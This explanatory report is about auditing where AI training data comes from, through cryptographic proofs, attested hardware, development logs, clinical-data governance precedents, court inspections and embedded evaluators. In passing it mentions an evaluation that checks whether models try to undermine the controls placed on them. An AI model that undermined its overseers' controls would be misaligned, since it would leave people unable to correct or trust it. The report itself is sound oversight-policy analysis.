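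The developer could then prove answers to questions about the hidden data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to its data and weights by publishing codes that prevent it from changing them later. The developer proves that the data produced the weights, and auditors can then request calculations on the data. An auditor might ask, for example, how many documents came from a particular website.

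The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviewed the largest demonstrations. The record for training was a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters, which took about 250 seconds to prove. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days. The step used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so proving a step of full training would take much longer.

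*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, in which a developer proves a finished model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses. The developer must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof does not show which data produced the model, but it could give an auditor trustworthy loss scores for membership inference on a model whose weights are secret.

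Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs could work for frontier models if auditors checked random steps instead of the whole run. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the training procedure before training, then hashes of intermediate results during it. The auditor installs devices that record the traffic between the developer's computers. Without them, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network devices and random samples of records fixed in advance.

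Nobody has built the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months and add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and they list 13 unsolved problems. Many leading models use both reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each token, and the design does not yet cover either.

### Attested hardware

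A developer can train the model inside a trusted execution environment instead of proving the computation mathematically. This is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with. The chip signs a statement of what software is running, and the auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's recent chips extend this protection to several connected GPUs.

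*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware with protected memory to link datasets to models. A large corpus does not fit in this memory, so a dishonest developer could alter it on disk after the software hashed it. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it. The combined hash does not depend on the reading order, so an auditor can compare it with a hash of the declared corpus.

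The team trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion. The checks added less than 11% to the time for common operations, not counting the overhead of the protected environment itself. Some work on datasets slowed down much more, such as calculating statistics for a whole collection of books, which took 42.5% longer when the software read the books from disk.

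That collection, BookCorpus, also shows that a dataset can have a correct hash and a false description. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe it as 74 million unpublished novels, but the 74 million items are sentences. It took up only 5.47 gigabytes of memory, or about 74 bytes per item. The hardware could correctly attest that a model had trained on this file without anyone noticing the mistake.

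The main weakness is that the developer usually has the machines in its own building. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks (those that extract secrets from clues such as timing). Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the signing key from even one GPU could destroy the security guarantees. An auditor also has to trust the few companies that make the chips, which could be a serious problem for an agreement between rival countries.

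### Signed manifests and development logs

A simpler record is a signed manifest, which lists the files in a corpus with their hashes, sources and licences. RAND lists the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials as one standard format. Hashing even a large corpus takes little compute compared with training on it. But the signature shows only who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, so a developer could sign an accurate manifest for a corpus it never used.

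The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in 2026 covers the whole development process. Software automatically logs events such as registering a dataset, starting a training run, saving a checkpoint and releasing a model. People add three kinds of entry:

- **Approvals**, such as permission to use a dataset
- **Waivers**, which allow an exception to the usual rules
- **Attestations**, such as a statement that the data are licensed

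Each of these includes the name of the person responsible and a reason. This could help an investigator find out who approved a pirate library, and when.

Every log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Ojewale and colleagues make cryptographic signatures optional. If they are used, each person, program or organisation that writes to the log signs its own entries. They tested the idea with a small program for common training software.

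The chain offers little protection if the developer controls the only copy. A developer that finished training in December could write a new log with entries dated from January, and software could calculate all the hashes in seconds. A log begun after training is little better than a written statement. The developer could also delete the most recent entries from an existing log, and the remaining chain would still be valid.

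Ojewale and colleagues suggest sending hashes to an outside time-stamping service. If an auditor received the latest hash every day from the start, the developer could not later rewrite the log unnoticed, though it could still have lied in the original entry. The hash of the corpus should reach the auditor before training begins. Otherwise, the developer could choose its official corpus after learning what the auditor was looking for.

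### Teaching a model to name its sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report which dataset an answer came from. Each dataset gets a tag. The model trains on every example in two forms, the usual one and one with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Developers can later add the marker to a question to make the model produce a tag.

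The team tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, including medical consultations and questions about fictional authors. The models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average. But a much smaller model that only classified the finished answers was right about 98% of the time, so the datasets were easy to tell apart. This makes the 96% score weak evidence that the tagged models had learned where their knowledge came from.

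In a harder test, the models could answer only with a letter, which left most answers too short for the outside methods to work with. The tagged models still did well, but they could also see the question, and its subject may have been enough to identify the dataset.

Developers have to add the tags during training, so the method cannot help with existing models. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags. If a developer labelled pirated novels as licensed books, the model would learn the false label. The method is useful to a developer that wants to find the source of bad behaviour in its own model, but an auditor should not rely on it.

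### Three separate guarantees

An auditor may want to establish that:

1. the developer used the declared data
2. the developer used nothing else
3. the declared data came from the stated source

The methods differ mainly on the first two:

| Method | Largest demonstration | Used the declared data? | Used nothing else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and memory tests | 124 million parameters (memory effect seen up to 1 billion) | Yes, apart from small omissions | Detects only large additions |
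| Exact replay on different GPUs | 117 million | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded steps with random replay | 2 billion | Very likely | Likely, if additions affect many steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | One fine-tuning step at 13 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Attested hardware | 124 million for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Manifest or development log | No obvious limit | No | No |
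| Source tags | 8 billion | Weak evidence | No |

Even a "yes" in the last column applies only to the training the method covers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could train on private data first and on the declared data afterwards. The auditor therefore has to confirm that training started from random weights, or ask for the same evidence about the earlier model it started from. The developer could also train the model further after the audit, so the auditor should compare a hash of the audited weights with a hash of the deployed model's weights.

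Indirect use is harder to rule out. A developer could train only on synthetic data, and prove it, even if the model that generated the data was trained on pirated novels. The proof would also have to cover that model's training data.

None of the methods in the table provides the third guarantee. Each can link a model to a file, but the file may have a false label. For licensed data, the supplier could sign a hash of what it delivered, and the auditor could match it with the hash in the training record. This would show where the file came from even if the auditor never saw the text. The proposal is an inference, but it needs no new technology. Most web pages have no such signature, so the auditor would still have to compare them with archived copies.

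## Who may inspect the data, and under what conditions

Even with the best cryptographic proof, somebody outside the company has to confirm where the data came from. Developers object to outside inspection because a corpus is commercially valuable and contains personal information. Hospitals have a similar problem, and over several decades they have found ways to let outsiders study patient records that can't be published.

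### Committees, agreements and the Five Safes

A researcher who wants sensitive health records usually applies to an access committee, which asks what the study is for, whether it is lawful and whether less data would do. After approval, the researcher's institution signs a data-use agreement, which typically forbids attempts to identify patients, limits who may see the records and specifies when the institution must delete them.

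PwC's *Data Release Review* (2014), an accounting firm's audit of English health data, describes the approvals required for medical research projects that followed patients over time. Each project needed permission from the committee responsible for identifiable data and from a research ethics committee. Projects that used death records also had to pass a legal check by the Office for National Statistics.

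Many data holders organise these controls under the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie and others developed at the Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. The last column below applies it to a training corpus, which is an inference:

| Element | Question about patient records | Question about a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is the study lawful and useful to the public? | Does the audit test a specific provenance claim? |
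| Safe people | Have the researchers had training and signed an agreement? | Are the auditors competent, and independent of the developer and its rivals? |
| Safe settings | Can anyone copy the records out? | Can auditors search the whole corpus without taking it away? |
| Safe data | Has the data holder removed details the study doesn't need? | Has the developer hidden personal details without also hiding the sources? |
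| Safe outputs | Could the results identify a patient? | Could the results reveal personal information or a trade secret? |

A strong control in one area can make up for a weak one in another. That is why researchers can download MIMIC-IV's de-identified records, while the more detailed English records stay in a secure research environment.

### Secure research environments

Researchers in a secure data environment log in to a remote computer or visit a locked room. They cannot copy files out, and a trained person checks any table or graph before they can take it away.

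Output checking is difficult because tables that look harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose a team publishes a table showing that 212 people in a town have a certain disease, and later publishes another showing that 211 people under 90 have it. Subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one person aged 90 or over has the disease, and neighbours might guess who it is. Checkers therefore suppress or round small numbers, and must keep track of what they released before.

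OpenSAFELY, a system that researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built in 2020 to study covid-19, lets researchers analyse general-practice records without seeing them. Researchers write their programs using invented records. OpenSAFELY then runs the programs on the real records, where the practices' software companies already store them, and shows the researchers only the checked results. It also publishes a log of the programs it runs.

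This design would suit a training corpus. An auditor could write and test a search program on the published Olmo 3 data, and the developer could then run it on the secret corpus. The auditor would need to confirm that the developer ran the program unchanged and on the right files, for example by using the attested hardware that Chantasantitam and colleagues tested.

A model trained inside a secure environment is an output of that environment, and it may have memorized patients' details. A British project called GRAIMATTER recommended in 2022 that data holders test such models for memorization before releasing them, including by simulating membership inference attacks. Health researchers use membership inference to protect the people in a dataset, but an auditor would use it to find out what the dataset contains.

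### Separating names from medical records

Linkage creates a further problem, because somebody has to see the identifiers. One solution is a trusted third party that sees names but no medical details. The SAIL Databank in Wales works like this:

1. A hospital splits its file in two and gives both halves the same row numbers.
2. It sends the names, addresses and birth dates to a Welsh NHS body, which replaces each person's details with a meaningless key.
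3. It sends the medical half to the databank at Swansea University.
4. The NHS body sends the keys and row numbers to the databank, which uses them to join the halves.

As with the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, this separation protects privacy but can hide linkage errors.

Some hospitals will not send names even to a third party. They can use privacy-preserving linkage, which compares encoded identifiers. The simplest version hashes each identifier, but then, as with documents, a single typing error prevents a match. An attacker can also hash every possible value and look for the same codes. An NHS number has ten digits and the last is a check digit, so there are fewer than a billion possibilities, and an ordinary graphics card could hash them all in seconds. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this attack, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key.

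Rainer Schnell and colleagues proposed a way to tolerate typing errors in 2009. They used Bloom filters, which developers also use to find repeated text:

1. Split the name into overlapping pairs of letters, counting the blanks at the beginning and end. "Smith" gives six pairs.
2. Start with a row of, say, 1,000 zeros. Use several keyed hash functions to choose positions for each pair, and change those zeros to ones.
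3. Send the row to whoever is linking the records.
4. Compare two rows by counting the ones they have in common.

"Smith" and "Smyth" share four of their six pairs, so their similarity is 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 6), or 0.67. Comparing their rows gives roughly the same figure, so the linker can tell that the names are similar without seeing either one.

The method can be very accurate. In 2014 Sean Randall and colleagues tested it on more than 26 million hospital admission records from New South Wales and Western Australia. They found no difference in linkage quality between it and ordinary probabilistic linkage with unencoded names.

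Encoding names as Bloom filters is less secure than it looks. The same name always produces the same row of bits, so the most common row in an English file probably stands for the most common surname. In 2011 Mehmet Kuzu and colleagues used such frequencies to recover names from Bloom filters. In 2020 Anushka Vidanage and colleagues described a more general attack, which compares the pattern of similarities among the encoded records with the pattern among names in a public list. Bloom filters are used because they preserve similarity, and this attack threatens any encoding with that property.

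Data holders can make the attacks harder by encoding several fields in one row, or by mixing a person's birth year into the hash. But if one hospital has the wrong birth year, its record will no longer match. In practice, hospitals combine encoding with contracts and restricted access.

### The Partridge review

Agreements are useful only if somebody checks that people follow them. In 2014 England's Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), later renamed NHS Digital, faced public anger over reports that its predecessor had given hospital data to an actuarial body. It asked one of its directors, Nick Partridge, to investigate. His *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) covers releases between April 2005 and March 2013 that might have allowed someone to identify patients.

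PwC did the detailed work in six weeks. It listed 3,059 releases, including 879 to universities and 588 to private companies. For two of them, nobody could say for certain who had received the data. PwC then tested about 10% of the releases against the rules that had applied at the time:

| Requirement | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| Committee approval for identifiable or sensitive data | 109 of 118 |
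| Ethics approval for research projects | 46 of 60 |
| Legal check for death records | 59 of 60 |
| Complete agreement for social care data | 7 of 15 |
| Any recorded agreement for screening data (all releases checked) | 17 of 32 |

A failure in the table does not always mean that someone broke the rules. When PwC followed up the 14 projects with no record of ethics approval, the universities showed that three had approval. Ten others had closed, and one still had no evidence of approval. Old hospital data releases were hard to check because a contractor, Northgate, had handled them until 2009 and kept many of its records on paper.

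The single failure on death records had the largest consequences, because it prompted PwC to check every project of that kind. PwC found eight more without legal clearance, and HSCIC suspended all nine. The service had approved 591 research projects in total. If all of them had needed the legal check, a random sample of 60 would have had about a 38% chance of including none of the nine. An auditor who finds one serious fault in a sample should therefore check every item of the same kind.

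Partridge also had HSCIC write to three reinsurance companies, asking them to delete data that their agreements would have let them keep until 2015 or 2016. His nine recommendations included a public register of all releases, a programme of audits to check how recipients used and deleted the data, and a technical way to give people access without sending them copies.

### What the review could not find

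PwC concluded that the faults were not "significant or systemic", but the evidence for this is fairly weak. PwC called its selection of releases "haphazard", an auditing term for a sample picked without a formal random method. The campaign group medConfidential objected in its *Partridge Review* that nobody could know whether such a sample was representative.

A more serious limitation is that PwC compared the data holder's records mainly with other records from the same organisation. It did not ask recipients to confirm what they had received, or check whether they had used the data as agreed and then deleted it. Some departments kept so few records that PwC had to use the central list of agreements as its list of releases. If a department had sent out data without telling the team that issued agreements, the release might not have appeared in any record. An auditor who relies on a developer's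 dataset register could miss an undeclared source in the same way.

Patients had no way of knowing where their records had gone, so it is little comfort that none had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality, as Partridge noted. Members of the House of Commons Health Committee questioned him about the releases that nobody could trace.

HSCIC acted on the criticism. *Summary of HSCIC progress against the review recommendations* (Partridge, 2014) covers the first six months, and HSCIC (2015) gave its board a further update on each recommendation, with an annex on secure access. HSCIC also began auditing universities, companies and other recipients, and published the results. These audits could examine what PwC had left out, such as where a recipient stored the data and whether it had deleted them. But in 2022 *The BMJ* reported that hundreds of breaches had gone unpunished. Recipients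 have less reason to fear an audit if they expect to keep their access afterwards.

### Court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's data

Copyright lawsuits provide the clearest examples of outsiders examining a frontier developer's training data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on an inspection procedure in a California case. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign confidentiality agreements, leave recording devices outside and accept limits on what they copied. Most of these rules are also common in secure research environments.

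In New York, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* and other newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers running on its systems) to search its training data for their articles. By late November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. Then OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' search data from one of the machines, and the newspapers lost a week of work. The engineers recovered much of the data, but the newspapers said that without the folder structure and original file names, they could not use it to determine where their articles had gone into the models.

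The newspapers' lawyers saw no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Either way, OpenAI controlled the auditors' working files. A neutral custodian should hold such files during an inspection, or there should at least be an encrypted backup that the developer cannot delete.

Inspectors also cannot examine data that no longer exist. In 2022, OpenAI deleted books1 and books2, two collections of books used to train GPT-3. The Authors Guild's lawyers thought the collections contained more than 100,000 published books. A company that runs a clinical trial has to keep its source records for years afterward so that inspectors can see them, and a similar rule for training data would be a simple improvement.

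Court inspection gives access to the training data, but only to people who sue and whose case survives long enough. The developer and its opponents negotiate the terms, and the public learns only what later appears in court documents. Inspection also costs far more than most authors could pay.

### The EU AI Office's powers

Two articles of the EU's AI Act let regulators get information from AI developers without a lawsuit. One of them, Article 91, allows the European Commission to demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and any additional information it needs to check their compliance. The AI Office has already used its power to request information.

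Under Article 92, the Commission can do its own evaluation of a model if that information is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to help, and can request access to the model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code.

Article 92 mentions the model and its source code but not the training data. The phrase "additional information" in Article 91 might cover a sample of documents or even a whole dataset, but this is an inference from the wording, and a developer would probably dispute it. Officials' clearest power over the training data is therefore to demand documents that describe it. They could compare those documents with the public summary, but they would find no discrepancy if both came from the same false internal record.

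### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities and risks, would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions but can require some redactions.

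Anthropic says training information is too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. METR's staff may therefore see much of it. But their task is to assess risk, and an employee's access to internal tools does not necessarily include the right to search the corpus for pirated books.

When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still give its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted information. Readers can see where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it contained. The Surgisphere case was much worse because the reviewers themselves were refused the evidence.

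OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors can receive "training and evaluation data", among other things, depending on what each assessment needs.

In practice, outside inspectors get data related to a particular safety question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether training encourages this. OpenAI will give the team selected models and "relevant training data". METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using records of the model's attempts at its tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with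 OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own safety tests.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, which would matter a great deal in an audit of data sources. If an engineer told an evaluator about an undeclared book collection, the evaluator could not publish that without finding the files or getting OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo may, however, tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

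The different kinds of access compare as follows:

| Who has access | Does it reach training data? | Could it test a provenance claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and experts suing OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for the works in dispute |
| AI Office, using Article 91 | Documents about the data, and perhaps the data | Partly |
| AI Office, using Article 92 | Not explicitly | Only indirectly, by testing the model |
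| METR at Anthropic | Possibly | Not its stated task |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, a selection | Not its stated task |
| METR at OpenAI | Yes, for one reinforcement learning run | Not its stated task |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Its task concerns safety tests | No |

Neither company seems to have asked an evaluator to check whether its public statements about data sources are true. This would not require a new institution, because both companies already work with evaluators, and OpenAI's terms allow access to training data when an assessment requires it.

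### A public repository of training data

In July 2026, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, completed two reports for the US health department that bring the clinical and AI fields together. *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) deals with how such a repository should be run, and *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) offers a model set of rules. *Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets*, from ASPE, the office that commissioned both reports, describes them as part of a project on electronic health records. The project also covers a scheme for labelling outcomes that matter to children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

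With a repository like this, a public body would look after AI training data, as NHS Digital looked after hospital records. But the main purpose of access would be to let people build or test models, whereas an auditor wants to see what data a company has already used.

The repository could still help an auditor in one way, by keeping a public register of which developer received which version of a dataset, as Partridge recommended for the NHS. If a developer later claimed to have trained on the repository's data, the auditor could confirm the delivery with a party that had no stake in the answer. If the repository also published a hash of every version, the auditor could check the developer's files against it. This is an inference, and the register would cover only a tiny part of a frontier model's training data.

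### Two methods that could transfer

A secure inspection room for training data is feasible, because OpenAI has already provided one. Size is not a serious obstacle for text. The deduplicated Olmo 3 web pages take up about 37 terabytes, which would fit on a couple of large hard drives. Making them quickly searchable takes more storage and computing, but far less than training a model. Images and video would take up much more space.

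Output checking is the hardest part of the clinical model to transfer to AI training corpora. A health data holder checks results to protect patients, and usually gains nothing by hiding a finding. A developer that checks an auditor's results can protect its reputation as well as its secrets, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing. A third party should therefore decide which results are released. The rules could allow some results to be released automatically, such as the number of a publisher's books found, and require a written reason for any redaction.

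Encoded list-matching also looks workable. A publisher could encode sentences from its books with a secret key, as Ben Zhao's hashing proposal in the *Bartz* case would allow, and the developer could encode its corpus with the same key. A third party would compare the codes and report only how many sentences from each book appeared in the corpus. The publisher would not see the corpus, and the developer would not learn which books the publisher was checking until there was a result.

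The attacks on encoded names would also work on encoded books, because published books are as easy to guess as common surnames. Anyone with both the key and the developer's codes could test for any book in print. The third party should therefore receive the codes without the key, and let each publisher check only for works it owns. The method would miss paraphrases, as any exact matching does, and the auditor would still need a hash of the corpus made before training to check that it had not been given a cleaned copy.

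### What developers lack

Access to clinical data developed through laws and research funders' conditions. Laws made data holders responsible for patient confidentiality and, in England, gave a public body the power to collect hospital records and decide who could use them. Partridge mentions that the Care Act 2014 then restricted potentially identifiable data to purposes that benefit health and social care. One research funder, the US National Institutes of Health, has required applicants since 2023 to plan how they will manage and share their data.

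Most AI developers get their money from investors and customers, who rarely demand that outsiders see the training corpus. No public body keeps a copy, so each developer decides who may inspect it unless a court or regulator intervenes. Governments could make access a condition of contracts, grants or computing time, but this would have little effect on a company that could do without them.

A public custodian could hold a sealed copy of each frontier corpus, to be opened under agreed conditions. This would prevent evidence from being lost, as it was with books1 and books2. But it would also put the industry's most valuable datasets in one place, which would attract thieves, and the custodian's copies might be unlawful. It would be safer for the custodian to hold only the hashes and for developers to be required to preserve the files.

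### Cost, secrecy and independence

Expense is a reasonable objection to mandatory access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which few developers could afford. But that money is for testing models and safeguards as well as for embedded staff, and searching a text corpus should cost a small fraction of it. An access rule could also exempt developers that publish their data, since anyone can already inspect it.

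Secrecy is a stronger objection, because each additional person with access could leak the data. But patient records are also extremely sensitive, and researchers use them every day. Developers have good reason to insist that inspectors work in a locked room and have their outputs checked, but less reason to refuse access altogether.

It is hard to ensure that an evaluator is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and entirely dependent on the company's permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons to want other evaluators too, but they do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and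 METR has published criticism of Anthropic.

Funding creates a similar conflict. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

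The NHS precedent was not fully independent either. Partridge sat on the board of the organisation that had inherited the problem and hired PwC. His review was still damaging enough that nine studies were suspended and the rules changed, partly because Parliament was watching and PwC's full report was public. AI developers could pay into a common fund and let a regulator choose the auditor. The auditor would then not have to worry about losing the next contract over an unwelcome finding.
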